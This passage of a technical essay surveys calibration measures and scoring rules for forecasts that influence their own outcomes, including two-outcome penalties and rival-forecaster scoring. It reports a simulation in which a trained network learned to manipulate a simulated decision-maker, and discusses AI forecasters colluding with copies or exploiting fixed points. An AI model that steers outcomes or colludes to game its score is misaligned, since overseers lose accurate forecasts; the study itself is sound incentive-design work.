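Haghtalab and colleagues use random subsampling to make the trick less effective. Their measure includes each forecast with probability one half, calculates the smooth calibration error of the selected forecasts, and averages over all possible selections. A lie that exactly cancels an earlier error in the full record often won't cancel it in a selection, because the selection might include only one of the two.

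In the example with 300 events, the smooth calibration error, totaled over the batch, averages about 4 for honest forecasts and 0 for the trick. With subsampling, the averages are about 2.8 and 2.1, so the trick still lowers the error, but by much less. By the general theorem, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error that any strategy could achieve.

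Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a strategy that keeps this error to the order of the square root of N even when an adversary chooses the outcomes after seeing the earlier forecasts. They count this as an advantage because good calibration is always achievable, but it is a drawback for a principal who wants information. Someone who knows nothing about the events can follow the strategy, and their error per forecast will tend to zero.

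Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, also require a low calibration error to guarantee that anyone who takes the forecasts at face value does almost as well as they would have done with the base rate. They prove that this guarantee conflicts with truthfulness. If a measure provides it and also penalizes honest forecasts of coin flips only lightly, then for some sequences the honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to N, while a dishonest forecaster's grows only with the square root of N.

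The difficulty is that a negligible difference between forecasts can change a decision and so have a large effect on the user. For example, someone may take an umbrella at a forecast of 0.501 but not at 0.499. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, because they then rarely fall exactly on such a boundary. Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a cut-off and takes the worst cut-off, whereas the ATB averages over cut-offs. With random subsampling, their measure is truthful up to a constant factor for independent events.

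### Why exact truthfulness is impossible in sequence

These results left open whether a better measure could be exactly truthful for forecasts made in sequence. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure can be, even when the events are independent.

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coin flips, then forecasts ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that every coin comes up tails. If that happens, an honest forecaster will have said 0.5 for ten events that didn't happen and 1 for ten that did, so the forecasts of 0.5 look badly calibrated. A forecaster who said 0.5 all 20 times would look perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happened. If the measure ignores the order of the forecasts and gives better scores to records that look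 calibrated, the best policy is to be honest unless all the coins come up tails, and in that case to lie by forecasting 0.5 for the certain events.

The full proof also covers measures that take order into account. It compares two ways of generating a random record. In the first, every forecast is 0.5 and a fair coin decides each outcome, so the forecasts are calibrated. The second is the same except that the forecast is 1 for every event that happens. Events forecast at 0.5 then never happen, so the forecasts are miscalibrated. Once N is large enough, a complete and sound measure must give the second kind of record a higher expected error.

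We can change the first kind of record into the second one position at a time, starting from the beginning. The expected error must rise at some position m, where the only change is that the forecast for an event that happens goes from 0.5 to 1. So there must be some history of earlier forecasts and outcomes after which 0.5 scores better than 1 for an event that happens.

The last step is to choose events that could produce that history. Each event is a fair coin flip where the history contains a forecast of 0.5, and certain where it contains a forecast of 1. Event m is also certain, and all later events are fair coin flips. A forecaster who says 0.5 for event m after exactly that history, and is honest otherwise, has a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

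The proof guarantees only a tiny gain, because the forecaster has to wait for one particular history. With fair coins, the gain is at least 2^(2 − N)/N times the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record. For 20 forecasts, this lower bound is about two ten-millionths of the difference.

Gokul and colleagues report that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two manuscripts from 2026. In those proofs, a measure must make honesty optimal even when the events depend on one another in arbitrary ways. This requirement is stricter than the one for independent events, so proving that no measure meets it rules out less.

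Under the stronger demand, Gokul and colleagues also calculate that if every event has a 3/4 chance, a truthful measure must give someone who honestly says 3/4 each time an expected error at least one third as large as that of someone who always says 1/2. A measure that keeps penalizing the second forecaster must therefore keep penalizing the first. If correct forecasts of certain outcomes receive no penalty, as Haghtalab and colleagues require of a complete measure, a forecaster who can influence the events would again gain by making them certain.

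### Nearly truthful measures under influence

Since the guaranteed gain from lying is so small, a measure can come very close to exact truthfulness. Gokul and colleagues divide the smooth calibration error by N, subtract an allowance for sampling error, and set any negative result to zero. In a large batch, an honest forecaster's error is almost always within the allowance, so the penalty is zero and lying cannot reduce it further.

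They then add the average Brier score, multiplied by a small weight. No forecaster can avoid the part of this score that comes from the uncertainty of the events, so the honest forecaster's tiny remaining disadvantage is also tiny as a proportion of the total. The allowance and the weight both shrink as the batch grows, which keeps the measure complete and sound. For large enough batches, the honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable expected error by a proportion that falls almost exponentially with N.

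This near-truthfulness again depends on the forecasts not influencing the events. One version of the measure sets both the allowance and the weight to N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts. In Example 1, announcing 0.65 for every appeal is wrong by only 0.0375, which is within the allowance. Only the added Brier score then affects the choice of announcement, and it is lowest at 0.65. The forecaster therefore exaggerates as much as for a single appeal, and would do so until the batch reached about half a million appeals. Under the simpler ATB, the best common announcement is already down to 0.6004 with a hundred appeals.

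In Example 2, steering 10,000 banks from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected error by 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, a thousand times as much as under the ATB. Inspecting their books would lower it by the same amount. Leaving out the Brier score removes both rewards, but then the forecaster in Example 1 can make any common announcement between about 0.47 and 0.73 with almost no penalty.

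## Scoring with repeated outcomes

Even an honest forecaster incurs a calibration penalty when chance makes the event rate differ from the forecast. This penalty shrinks as events become more certain, so the forecaster is tempted to make them more certain. Scoring a large batch of events weakens this temptation but does not remove it. A principal can remove it with just two outcomes if both follow the same forecast, are independent and have the same probability. For example, a charity might announce one forecast for the same appeal in two similar towns whose donors have no contact with each other.

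### The two-outcome penalty

Let p be the forecast, and let y₁ and y₂ be the two outcomes, each 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

For a forecast of 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 if both appeals succeed, 0.36 if both fail, and −0.24 (a bonus) if only one succeeds.

If both events have probability q, each factor averages p − q. The factors are independent, so the expected penalty is the product of their averages, (p − q)². The Brier penalty has the extra term q(1 − q) because it multiplies a single outcome's error by itself.

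The two-outcome penalty also equals

½[(p − y₁)² + (p − y₂)²] − ½(y₁ − y₂)²,

which is the average Brier penalty minus a refund of 0.5 whenever the outcomes differ. They differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the refund averages q(1 − q), the part of the Brier penalty that rewards certainty. Refunding the forecaster's stated uncertainty, p(1 − p), led to dishonesty because a false report could increase the refund without changing the event. The new refund depends only on the outcomes, and on average it cancels the uncertainty term whatever the forecaster does to q.

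In Example 1, if both appeals respond to the announcement in the same way, the expected penalty is (0.75p − 0.45)² = 0.5625(p − 0.6)², which is zero only at the honest announcement of 0.60. In Example 2, with two similar banks, both announcements are accurate and have an expected penalty of zero.

| Announcement | Expected Brier penalty | Expected two-outcome penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1: 0.60 (honest) | 0.24000 | 0 |
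| Example 1: 0.65 | 0.23875 | 0.0014 |
| Example 2: 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Example 2: 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |

The scheme therefore passes the honesty test and the indifference test. A forecaster who spread rumours about both banks and then accurately announced 0.9 would also gain nothing.

### Why two outcomes are enough

A single-event score can't be strictly proper and also give every honest forecast the same expected score, because each report's expected score is linear in the event's probability. With two independent outcomes that each have probability q, the expected penalty for reporting p can be a parabola in q that is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so all honest forecasts get the same expected score and any other forecast gets a worse one.

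The rule that proper scores have convex honest-score curves still applies to the two-outcome penalty. A pair of events has three possible results (both happen, one does, or neither does), so a forecast for the pair is a point in a triangle, and the honest-score surface above the triangle is convex. But if the events are independent and each has probability q, the three results have probabilities q², 2q(1 − q) and (1 − q)², which trace a curved path through the triangle as q changes. A convex surface can be level along a curved path, like a contour line around a valley.

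### A general version

Boeken and colleagues propose the general version, which scores the forecaster only on the divergence. The divergence is the extra expected penalty for a wrong report, measured relative to the distribution that holds once the forecast is published.

Their theorem assumes that the underlying score is proper in the ordinary sense and that every pattern of influence considered has a correct forecast. This excludes cases like the stylised outbreak, where no forecast could be right. Under these assumptions, the divergence is never negative and is zero for a correct forecast. If the score is strictly proper, the divergence is zero only for forecasts that are right about every action with some chance of being taken. Their other solution, paying the forecaster according to the value the decision-maker obtains, assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.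 Charging for divergence also works when the forecast affects the outcome directly.

The principal doesn't know the true distribution, but an estimate that is right on average gives a forecaster who maximises expected pay the same incentive. Suppose that n independent outcomes follow a forecast p, and the event happens in a fraction r of them. The estimate for the Brier score is

(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

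The squared gap between the forecast p and the observed rate r averages (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true probability and n is the number of outcomes. The extra q(1 − q)/n arises because r varies by chance. The subtracted term has the same average, so the penalty averages (p − q)². The formula equals the average of the two-outcome penalty over all pairs of outcomes. For example, if ten appeals follow a forecast of 0.6 and seven succeed, the forecaster gets a bonus of about 0.013. If four succeed, the forecaster gets a penalty of about 0.013.

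When the forecaster gives a separate probability for each action, the principal applies the formula to each probability and weights the results by how often people took the corresponding action. This requires at least two outcomes for every action taken. The paper also gives an estimator for numerical outcomes that subtracts half the average distance between pairs of outcomes.

Boeken and colleagues checked the estimators on simulated data. One plan has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25. A third of the time, the manager picks a plan at random. Otherwise, the manager adopts the worse plan only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the better plan's is at most 0.4. Under the Brier score, a truthful forecaster expects a penalty of 0.24, while one who forecasts 0.4 for both plans expects 0.22. Penalizing only the divergence reverses the order, with an expected penalty of 0 for the truthful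 forecaster and 0.02 for the other.

The simulations compared the correct forecasts with forecasts that were 0.2 too high for both plans, using samples of between 2 and 46 outcomes. (The paper reports generating 10,000 datasets for each case, but then refers to "those 400 repetitions".) The simulations confirmed that the corrected estimate is unbiased. Without the correction, the estimated divergence was biased in small samples, but the bias shrank as the samples grew. The same was true of an alternative that divides each Brier score by the estimated probability of the action. The simulations test the arithmetic but not how forecasters would behave, because no forecaster in them chose what to report.

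An unbiased penalty can still be very noisy. Boeken and colleagues note that the noise doesn't affect whether honesty is optimal, which is true for a forecaster who cares only about average pay. But with two outcomes, the standard deviation of an honest forecaster's penalty is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when q is 0.9, so a forecaster who dislikes risk would still prefer to push the banks towards failure.

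Noise also makes small lies hard to detect. In Example 1, the exaggerated 0.65 adds only 0.0014 to the average penalty. Reducing the standard error of an honest forecaster's average penalty to that size would take about 29,000 separate pairs of appeals. If all the appeals belong to a single group, about 240 are enough.

### The same correction in meteorology

Meteorologists had already found this correction when they tried to measure calibration more accurately. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual estimates of Murphy's three terms are biased. Reliability comes out too high on average and uncertainty too low, while resolution can be wrong in either direction. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out their correction. For each group of n_k forecasts out of N, in which the event happened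 at rate r_k, it subtracts

(n_k/N) × r_k(1 − r_k)/(n_k − 1)

from the reliability term. This is the same correction as in the estimator of Boeken and colleagues, with groups of forecasts in place of actions.

For the rain forecaster who said 0.2 and 0.8, the correction lowers the reliability term from 0.01 to 0.0069. Resolution falls slightly to 0.0894 and uncertainty rises to 0.2424, so, apart from rounding, the Brier score is still 0.16.

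Siegert tested the correction on artificial forecasts whose true reliability term was 0.0338. Over 100 trials of 250 forecasts each, the ordinary estimate was on average 0.0032 too high. The corrected estimate was on average 0.0012 too low, which could easily be chance. He also analysed ten years of daily forecasts of whether the next day's temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. The correction reduced the estimated reliability term from 0.0009 to 0.0004, so more than half of the apparent calibration error may have been sampling noise. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) also warns that the uncorrected terms exaggerate how good the score would be after recalibration.

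Ferro and Fricker also prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased, because of groups that contain only one forecast. The average of anything calculated from a single outcome is linear in q, but the squared error (p − q)² is quadratic, so no formula's average can equal it for every q. The correction therefore leaves out groups of one. The same linearity is why no single-event score can pass both the honesty test and the indifference test.

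The corrected reliability term can be negative, which is awkward for a measure of error, so Ferro and Fricker recommend a modification. But a principal who is paying forecasters should not simply replace negative penalties with zero, because the forecaster would again gain by making events more certain. The two-outcome penalty for an honest forecast of q would then average 2q²(1 − q)², which is 0.125 when q is 0.5 and 0.016 when q is 0.9.

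### Where repeats exist

True repeats are rare outside games of chance. A particular bank either fails this year or doesn't, and another bank has different loans and managers.

Computer simulations can provide as many repeats as needed. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to forecast events in a city-building game, a strategy game and a model of an epidemic. For the two games, they saved the state of each simulated world and replayed it 1,000 times with different random numbers. They used the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability q, and for events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, they set the penalty at (p − q)². With 1,000 replays, chance adds at most 0.00025 to this penalty on average, so correcting for it makes little difference. In the city-building game, 1,000 replays of a saved state took under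 two minutes on one processor core.

The idea of scoring forecasts by rerunning a simulated world predates Lee and colleagues' benchmark. They mention a 2017 proposal by a US intelligence research agency to grade forecasts about alternative histories this way, and they point out that the real world gives us "only a single timeline". In their benchmark, the forecasts don't affect the simulated worlds. To test a forecaster who can influence the outcome, a designer would have to let the simulated people read and respond to the forecast in every replay.

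Medicine has something close to repeated outcomes when several experts label the same case. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) uses two or more labels per case to obtain unbiased estimates of how well a model predicts the labels, including how often two labels will disagree. A hospital could apply the two-outcome penalty to a system that predicts whether a doctor will call a scan abnormal, as long as the second doctor doesn't see the first one's opinion. But only the doctor's judgement is repeated, since there is only one answer to whether the patient has the disease.

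### When information pays

Whether the penalty rewards information depends on what the principal counts as a repeat. Suppose again that the chance of rain each morning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. If each day could happen twice from the same starting conditions, someone who always said 0.4 would receive an average penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, and someone who knew the chance each morning would receive none. The scheme therefore passes the informativeness test with true repeats.

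In the simulated city-building game, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate from other cities on events with chances between 0.05 and 0.95. In the simulated strategy game, none beat the base rate, which had an average penalty of 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best model. Part of the models' penalty may have been unavoidable, because each replay started from the complete saved state, while the models had only a written report of it.

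But real days happen only once, so the principal has to pair different days that received the same forecast. If the forecast is always 0.4, the chances of rain on the two days are unrelated. When the forecast is off by 0.3 on one day, the error on the other day is as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the same one, so the expected penalty is zero. The informed forecaster's expected penalty is also zero, so being informed doesn't improve the expected score, as with the reliability term. Similarly, if a principal treats all shaky banks as repeats of one another, an analyst gains nothing by finding out which ones are weakest.

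Even with true repeats, a score that rewards research also rewards steering. Suppose two banks hold the same loans, which give each bank either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of failing, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Announcing 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.16. The forecaster can avoid it by inspecting the loans, or by starting rumours that raise both banks' chances of failing to 0.9 whatever the loans are worth. The forecaster gains the same amount either way, as under the Brier score. But a forecaster who has already inspected the loans no longer gains by steering, which is an improvement.

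### Choosing among honest forecasts

Both announcements in Example 2 have an expected penalty of zero, so any other motive can decide between them. A forecaster who has bet against the banks' shares will announce 0.9, and an AI system might prefer 0.9 because of an accident of training. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect outcomes, notes that a forecast can be perfectly accurate about its own effect and still have an arbitrarily bad ordinary score. The repeated-outcome penalty ignores differences in ordinary score between fixed points, as the indifference test requires, so it gives no guidance about which one to choose.

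Strong influence also reduces the penalty for false forecasts. In the earlier case where publishing p makes the probability 0.9p + 0.06, falsely announcing certainty has an expected penalty of only 0.0016, which a small outside interest could outweigh.

A principal who prefers one outcome can use a small deduction to steer an indifferent forecaster toward it. In Example 2, deducting 0.01 for each failed bank is enough to make 0.5 the better announcement, whereas the Brier score needed a fine of 0.4 just to make the announcements equally good. Such deductions slightly bias forecasts elsewhere. In Example 1, deducting 0.01 for each successful appeal would lower the best announcement from 0.60 to about 0.596.

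*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that the freedom to choose among fixed points is more worrying than the forecaster's influence on the outcome, because an AI system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing. In one example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. Heitzig proposes that the system answer with a set of probabilities.

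The calculation builds a set of probabilities, starting with the event's probability if the system gives no answer. It then adds the probability that would result from announcing any selection of the numbers already in the set, along with any limits the numbers approach, and repeats this until nothing new appears. However readers narrow down the set, the resulting probability will still be in it. The rule determines the whole set, so the system has no choice to make.

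Heitzig proposes answering questions about a single probability with an interval. Under a mild assumption about how readers react, the interval runs from the probability if no answer is given to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. In Example 1 the answer would be "0.50 to 0.60". An interval is less useful than a single number to someone who has to make a decision. It is also hard to combine with a penalty for inaccuracy because, as Heitzig notes, proper scores are poorly suited to eliciting sets.

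### Correlated outcomes

The results in this part are newly derived here. If the two outcomes aren't independent, the expected penalty becomes

(p − q)² + c,

where c is their covariance, the probability that both events happen minus q². It is positive if the outcomes tend to agree and negative if they tend to differ.

When the two outcomes have positive covariance, an honest forecaster again expects a lower penalty if the outcomes are more certain. Suppose a possible recession gives the two banks' outcomes a correlation of 0.1. The covariance is then 0.1 × q(1 − q), so an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.025 when q is 0.5 and 0.009 when q is 0.9. The incentive to steer is a tenth as large as under the Brier score. With the same correlation between the appeals in Example 1, the best announcement is 0.6045. If the outcomes always agree, the two-outcome penalty equals the Brier penalty.

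Negative covariance gives the forecaster a new incentive to make the outcomes disagree. Suppose that a forecaster can bring down one bank and rescue the other, and picks at random which one fails. Each bank then has a 0.5 chance of failing, so announcing 0.5 is honest, and the forecaster collects a bonus of 0.25 every time. The forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, so a principal who looked only at failure rates would see nothing wrong. The principal could detect the manipulation by checking the outcomes together, since the two banks never both fail or both survive.

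The forecaster can also gain without any correlation by raising one bank's chance of failure to 0.9 and lowering the other's to 0.1. Announcing 0.5 for both then earns an average bonus of 0.16. Skill scores create the same incentive to push the probabilities of events apart.

The principal must also require a single announcement for both events. If the forecaster could forecast each event separately, and both had even odds, announcing 0 for one and 1 for the other would earn 0.25 on average, even though both forecasts would be false.

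The temptation can become stronger if one outcome arrives early. Suppose the forecaster gives a forecast of 0.9 and the first bank survives. The forecaster will then pay 0.81 if the second bank also survives but receive a bonus of 0.09 if it fails, which creates a large stake in its failure. A principal can avoid this by keeping the first result secret until the second is known, though this is hardly possible with a bank.

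Adding more outcomes reduces the gain from contrived disagreement. With n banks at even odds, the most the forecaster can gain is 0.25/(n − 1), by arranging for exactly half of them to fail. For 100 banks this is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the gain for two. But adding outcomes doesn't reduce the loss from a shared cause such as a recession. If every pair of banks has a correlation of 0.1, an honest forecaster at even odds expects to lose 0.025, however many banks there are.

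## Scoring forecasters against each other

If an event happens twice, a principal can use the two outcomes to cancel the part of the Brier penalty that comes from uncertainty, but most events happen only once. With a second forecaster, the principal can make the same correction using a single outcome. When two people forecast the same event, its uncertainty adds the same amount to each person's expected penalty, so it cancels if the principal pays each of them according to the difference between their penalties.

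### Why certainty cancels out

Let a and b be the two forecasts and q the event's true probability. The first forecaster receives the second one's Brier penalty minus their own, which averages

[(b − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(a − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (b − q)² − (a − q)².

The second forecaster's score is the first's with the opposite sign, so the two always add up to zero. The rival's forecast serves as the benchmark, as the base rate does in a skill score. A historical base rate doesn't change when someone steers the event, but a rival who knows about the steering changes their forecast to account for it.

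In Example 1, suppose the principal publishes the average of the two forecasts, and donors respond to that. The first forecaster's expected pay then works out at

0.75[(b − 0.6)² − (a − 0.6)²].

Only the second term depends on the forecaster's own announcement, and it is smallest at 0.60. Each forecaster therefore does best by announcing 0.60, whatever the other one says, and when both do so they each earn zero. Against an honest rival, exaggerating to 0.65 loses about 0.0019, whereas under the Brier score it gained 0.00125. (The calculations for both examples are newly derived here.)

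Honest forecasting is also still the best strategy when influence is much stronger. When publishing p made the probability 0.9p + 0.06, a forecaster scored alone with the Brier score announced certain success. With a rival, the factor of 0.75 falls to 0.1, but 0.60 is still the best announcement. A forecaster who claims certainty against an honest rival loses 0.016.

In Example 2, suppose the principal publishes the first forecaster's announcement and lets the second see it before forecasting. If the first says 0.9, so does the second, and both earn zero. Both also earn zero if the first says 0.5, so neither gains from a run on the bank.

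The order matters because, if the two forecast at the same time, the first would gain by announcing a number the second did not expect. If the second said 0.5 and the first said 0.9, the second would be wrong by 0.4 once the public heard 0.9, and the first would gain 0.16.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Conditional forecasts predict what would happen under each action the decision-maker might take. As the earlier example of two plans showed, they still let a forecaster influence the decision, because the forecasts for rejected actions are never tested.

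That example, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, comes from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) uses their version, which applies the logarithmic score.

| Forecasts for the better and worse plan | Plan adopted | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | Better | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | Worse | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 |

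The forecaster gains 0.13 by running down the better plan.

Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric score solves this problem if the principal always adopts the plan that looks best. A symmetric score treats success and failure alike, so honest forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 have the same expected score. An honest forecast's expected score is a convex function of the probability, so an honest forecast of 0.5, which lies between them, must earn less. Principals like symmetric scores because using them doesn't require saying in advance how good or bad each outcome would be, which is very hard when there are many.

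In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient the risk is 90 per cent, but extra care would lower it to 20 per cent. No forecast can be right, and the one that scores best is exactly 70 per cent, just low enough for the unit to withhold the extra care.

Separate forecasts of the risk with and without the extra care each have a correct value. But under the Brier score, an honest forecast of 20 per cent with the care has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for one of 90 per cent without it. The forecaster therefore expects a lower penalty from falsely claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90 per cent.

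### Two forecasters and an optimistic principal

Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters, all of whom know the true probabilities. Each gives a forecast for every action. After the principal acts and sees the outcome, each forecaster receives their score for the chosen action minus the others' average score for it.

The principal also needs a rule for choosing an action when forecasters disagree. The simplest rule is to judge each action only by the forecast most favourable to it, then take the action that looks best. The first version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) calls a principal who follows this rule optimistic.

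With the two plans and the Brier score, suppose one forecaster says 0.2 for the better plan and the other truthfully says 0.5. The principal believes the 0.5 and adopts the better plan, and the first forecaster expects to lose 0.09. If both say 0.2, the principal adopts the worse plan and both score zero. But then either could switch to 0.5, get the better plan adopted, and expect to gain the 0.09 that the other would lose.

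Hudson's main theorem is that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasters tell the truth about that action. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster can raise their expected score by changing only their own forecast.

The proof begins by showing that everyone's expected score in equilibrium is zero. With two forecasters, this follows because their scores add up to zero and either could get zero by copying the other. The rest of the proof rules out two kinds of lie.

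1. Suppose that some forecast makes an inferior action look better than the best action really is. The principal then takes an action that someone has oversold. Another forecaster could tell the truth about it without changing the principal's choice, since the principal heeds only the most favourable forecast. This forecaster would outscore the overseller and so expect more than zero, which is impossible in equilibrium.
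2. Suppose instead that someone undersells the best action. Another forecaster could tell the truth about it, which would be enough to get the principal to take it, and would again expect more than zero.

The proof depends on the principal's optimism. If the principal were pessimistic and heeded the least favourable forecast for each action, telling the truth might not be enough to get the better plan adopted. Suppose both forecasters said 0.2 for the better plan and 0.25 for the worse one. If one of them switched to 0.5 for the better plan, the principal would still choose the worse one. To change the decision, that forecaster would also have to lie about the worse plan by putting its chance below 0.2.

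The principal may find it hard to stay optimistic in practice, because that means ignoring half of the advice whenever two forecasters disagree. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, under a mild condition on the principal's preferences, but it can fail with more. Suppose six forecasters all give the better plan no chance of success and the worse plan a 0.25 chance. A single dissenter can raise the better plan's average only to about 0.17 and lower the worse plan's only to about 0.21, so the principal still adopts the worse plan.

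Forecasts for rejected actions are less reliable. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about them, and loses nothing unless the lie is large enough for a rival to exploit. The rival would persuade the principal to take the misdescribed action and then outscore the liar. In the two-plan example, this threat keeps forecasts for the worse plan between 0.08 and 0.5 under the logarithmic score, but only between 0 and 0.5 under the Brier score.

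A principal who wants honest forecasts for every action could always choose an action on which the forecasters disagree. In theory, this makes honesty the only equilibrium. But Hudson points out that even tiny errors would then lead the principal to choose actions regardless of merit. A safer alternative is to choose at random among the actions the principal finds acceptable, which gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about those actions.

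Vague descriptions of the actions leave room for influence too. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecaster can still affect what the diner orders. Describing every action in detail makes the list very long, but the principal can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half would lead to the better result. Searching a thousand actions this way takes about ten comparisons.

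Hudson also proves that this way of scoring is essentially unique. If a symmetric score provides these guarantees for any consistent set of preferences, it must be the forecaster's own score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from a term that depends only on the others' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when developers train AI systems to predict. Without these guarantees, an ordinary score can still produce honest forecasts in some cases, such as when the best action is also the most predictable.

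### Tests in a simulated world

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best but gave every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson then trained other networks to forecast the outcomes, and deliberately let the training account for how each forecast would affect the principal's choice.

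The first experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of competition. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts and scored them against each other.

The network without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With either kind of competition, both the principal's results and the accuracy across all eight actions kept improving.

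The second experiment started with a network that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Hudson compared both kinds of competition with training that ignored the effect of forecasts on the principal's choice. Competition against an identical copy gave about the same results as ignoring the effect. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and left the principal better off.

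Training against an identical copy adds little to what the algebra already implies. Because the copy always gets the same score as the forecaster, changing the principal's action can't change the difference between their scores, and each training step only improves the forecast. This is almost the same as the training described earlier that takes the outcome as given. The simulated principal also took every action with some probability, so every forecast was sometimes tested. That is an easier case than the one in the main theorem. But Hudson also tried a principal who never took actions with below-median expected value, and found no major change.

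The theorem doesn't cover disagreement, so the results for slightly different forecasts are more informative. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ on an action, the more accurate forecaster gains if the principal takes it, and that this helps training correct the other forecaster. Outside training, the incentive to get that action taken can work against the principal.

### Two older answers

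Economists and computer scientists had already found two other ways to get honest advice about actions. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the principal choose an action at random and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of that action. If the principal adopts the worse plan one time in 100, its forecast then counts 100 times as much, so on average every forecast counts equally and the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. But every action, however bad, must have some chance of being chosen, and the possible payments grow without limit as that chance shrinks. They admit it isn't credible that a manager would hire the slower of two developers to keep forecasters honest. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choices by giving the forecaster shares in the principal's project, whose payout depends on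 how well it goes. The forecaster then recommends the best action, and the number of shares the forecaster buys at different prices reveals the project's expected value. They prove that a principal who wants the best recommendation can't also strictly reward accuracy about anything else, such as the risk of a particular outcome. Hudson's scheme obtains the full forecast for the chosen action without random choices or a measure of the project's value, but only if the principal can find a well-matched rival.

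### When one forecaster knows more

A forecaster whose rival knows less can still gain by steering the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers, who asks experts how likely each is to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 0.6 for developer A and 0.8 for developer B, but one expert knows that A's chance is really 0.7. The manager pays experts for improving on the current forecasts and uses the latest ones to decide. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right, and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn more by claiming that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improvement to A's forecast.

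Hudson's optimistic rule prevents this particular lie. If the current forecasts belong to a rival, the manager still considers the rival's forecast of 0.8 for B. To get A hired, the expert would have to give A an inflated forecast, such as 0.81. Under the Brier score, the expert's error would then be 0.11 and the rival's 0.10, so the expert would do slightly worse than the rival.

But if the rival had put A's chance at 0.5, the rival's error would be 0.2, and the expert would gain 0.028 by getting the slower developer hired. The expert can profit from steering the decision whenever the rival's error about an action is larger than the lie needed to get that action chosen.

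Optimism can also mislead the principal when the expert is honest. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, but an expert knows that the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the company bases its choice on the latest forecasts, the expert earns nothing by being honest and 2/9 by claiming that wind can't make a profit.

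If the current forecasts came from a rival and the company were optimistic, the expert wouldn't need to lie. The company would believe the rival's forecast of 2/3, invest in solar, and pay the expert 2/9 for disagreeing. Averaging the two experts' forecasts wouldn't help, because solar would still look better, at 1/2.

Hudson leaves relaxing the assumption of equal knowledge to future work, and notes that slight differences between forecasts in the experiments did not lead to dishonesty. But those differences came from random changes within a single network, so they are weak evidence about a forecaster with a lasting advantage on a particular subject.

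### Copies and collusion

A developer could ensure that both forecasters have equal knowledge by having an AI system compete with a copy of itself. This works if the system treats the copy's forecast as fixed. If it reasons that the copy will always give the same answer, it expects a score of zero whatever it says, so the score gives it no reason to be honest.

Two forecasters can't take money from the principal by colluding, because their scores add up to zero. But they also lose nothing by agreeing to lie. If both say 0.2 for the better plan, they earn zero, just as they would by telling the truth. A small outside interest in the worse plan could therefore be enough to make them do so. Each could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement, so the principal's protection depends on the forecasters not trusting each other.

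Cooperation among forecasters can also help the principal. When the principal averages many forecasts, one honest dissenter may be unable to change the decision, but a group can. Hudson proves that if forecasters can form groups to raise their scores, a principal who averages their forecasts will choose the best action, however many forecasters there are. The proof assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores.

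### Bribing the candidate

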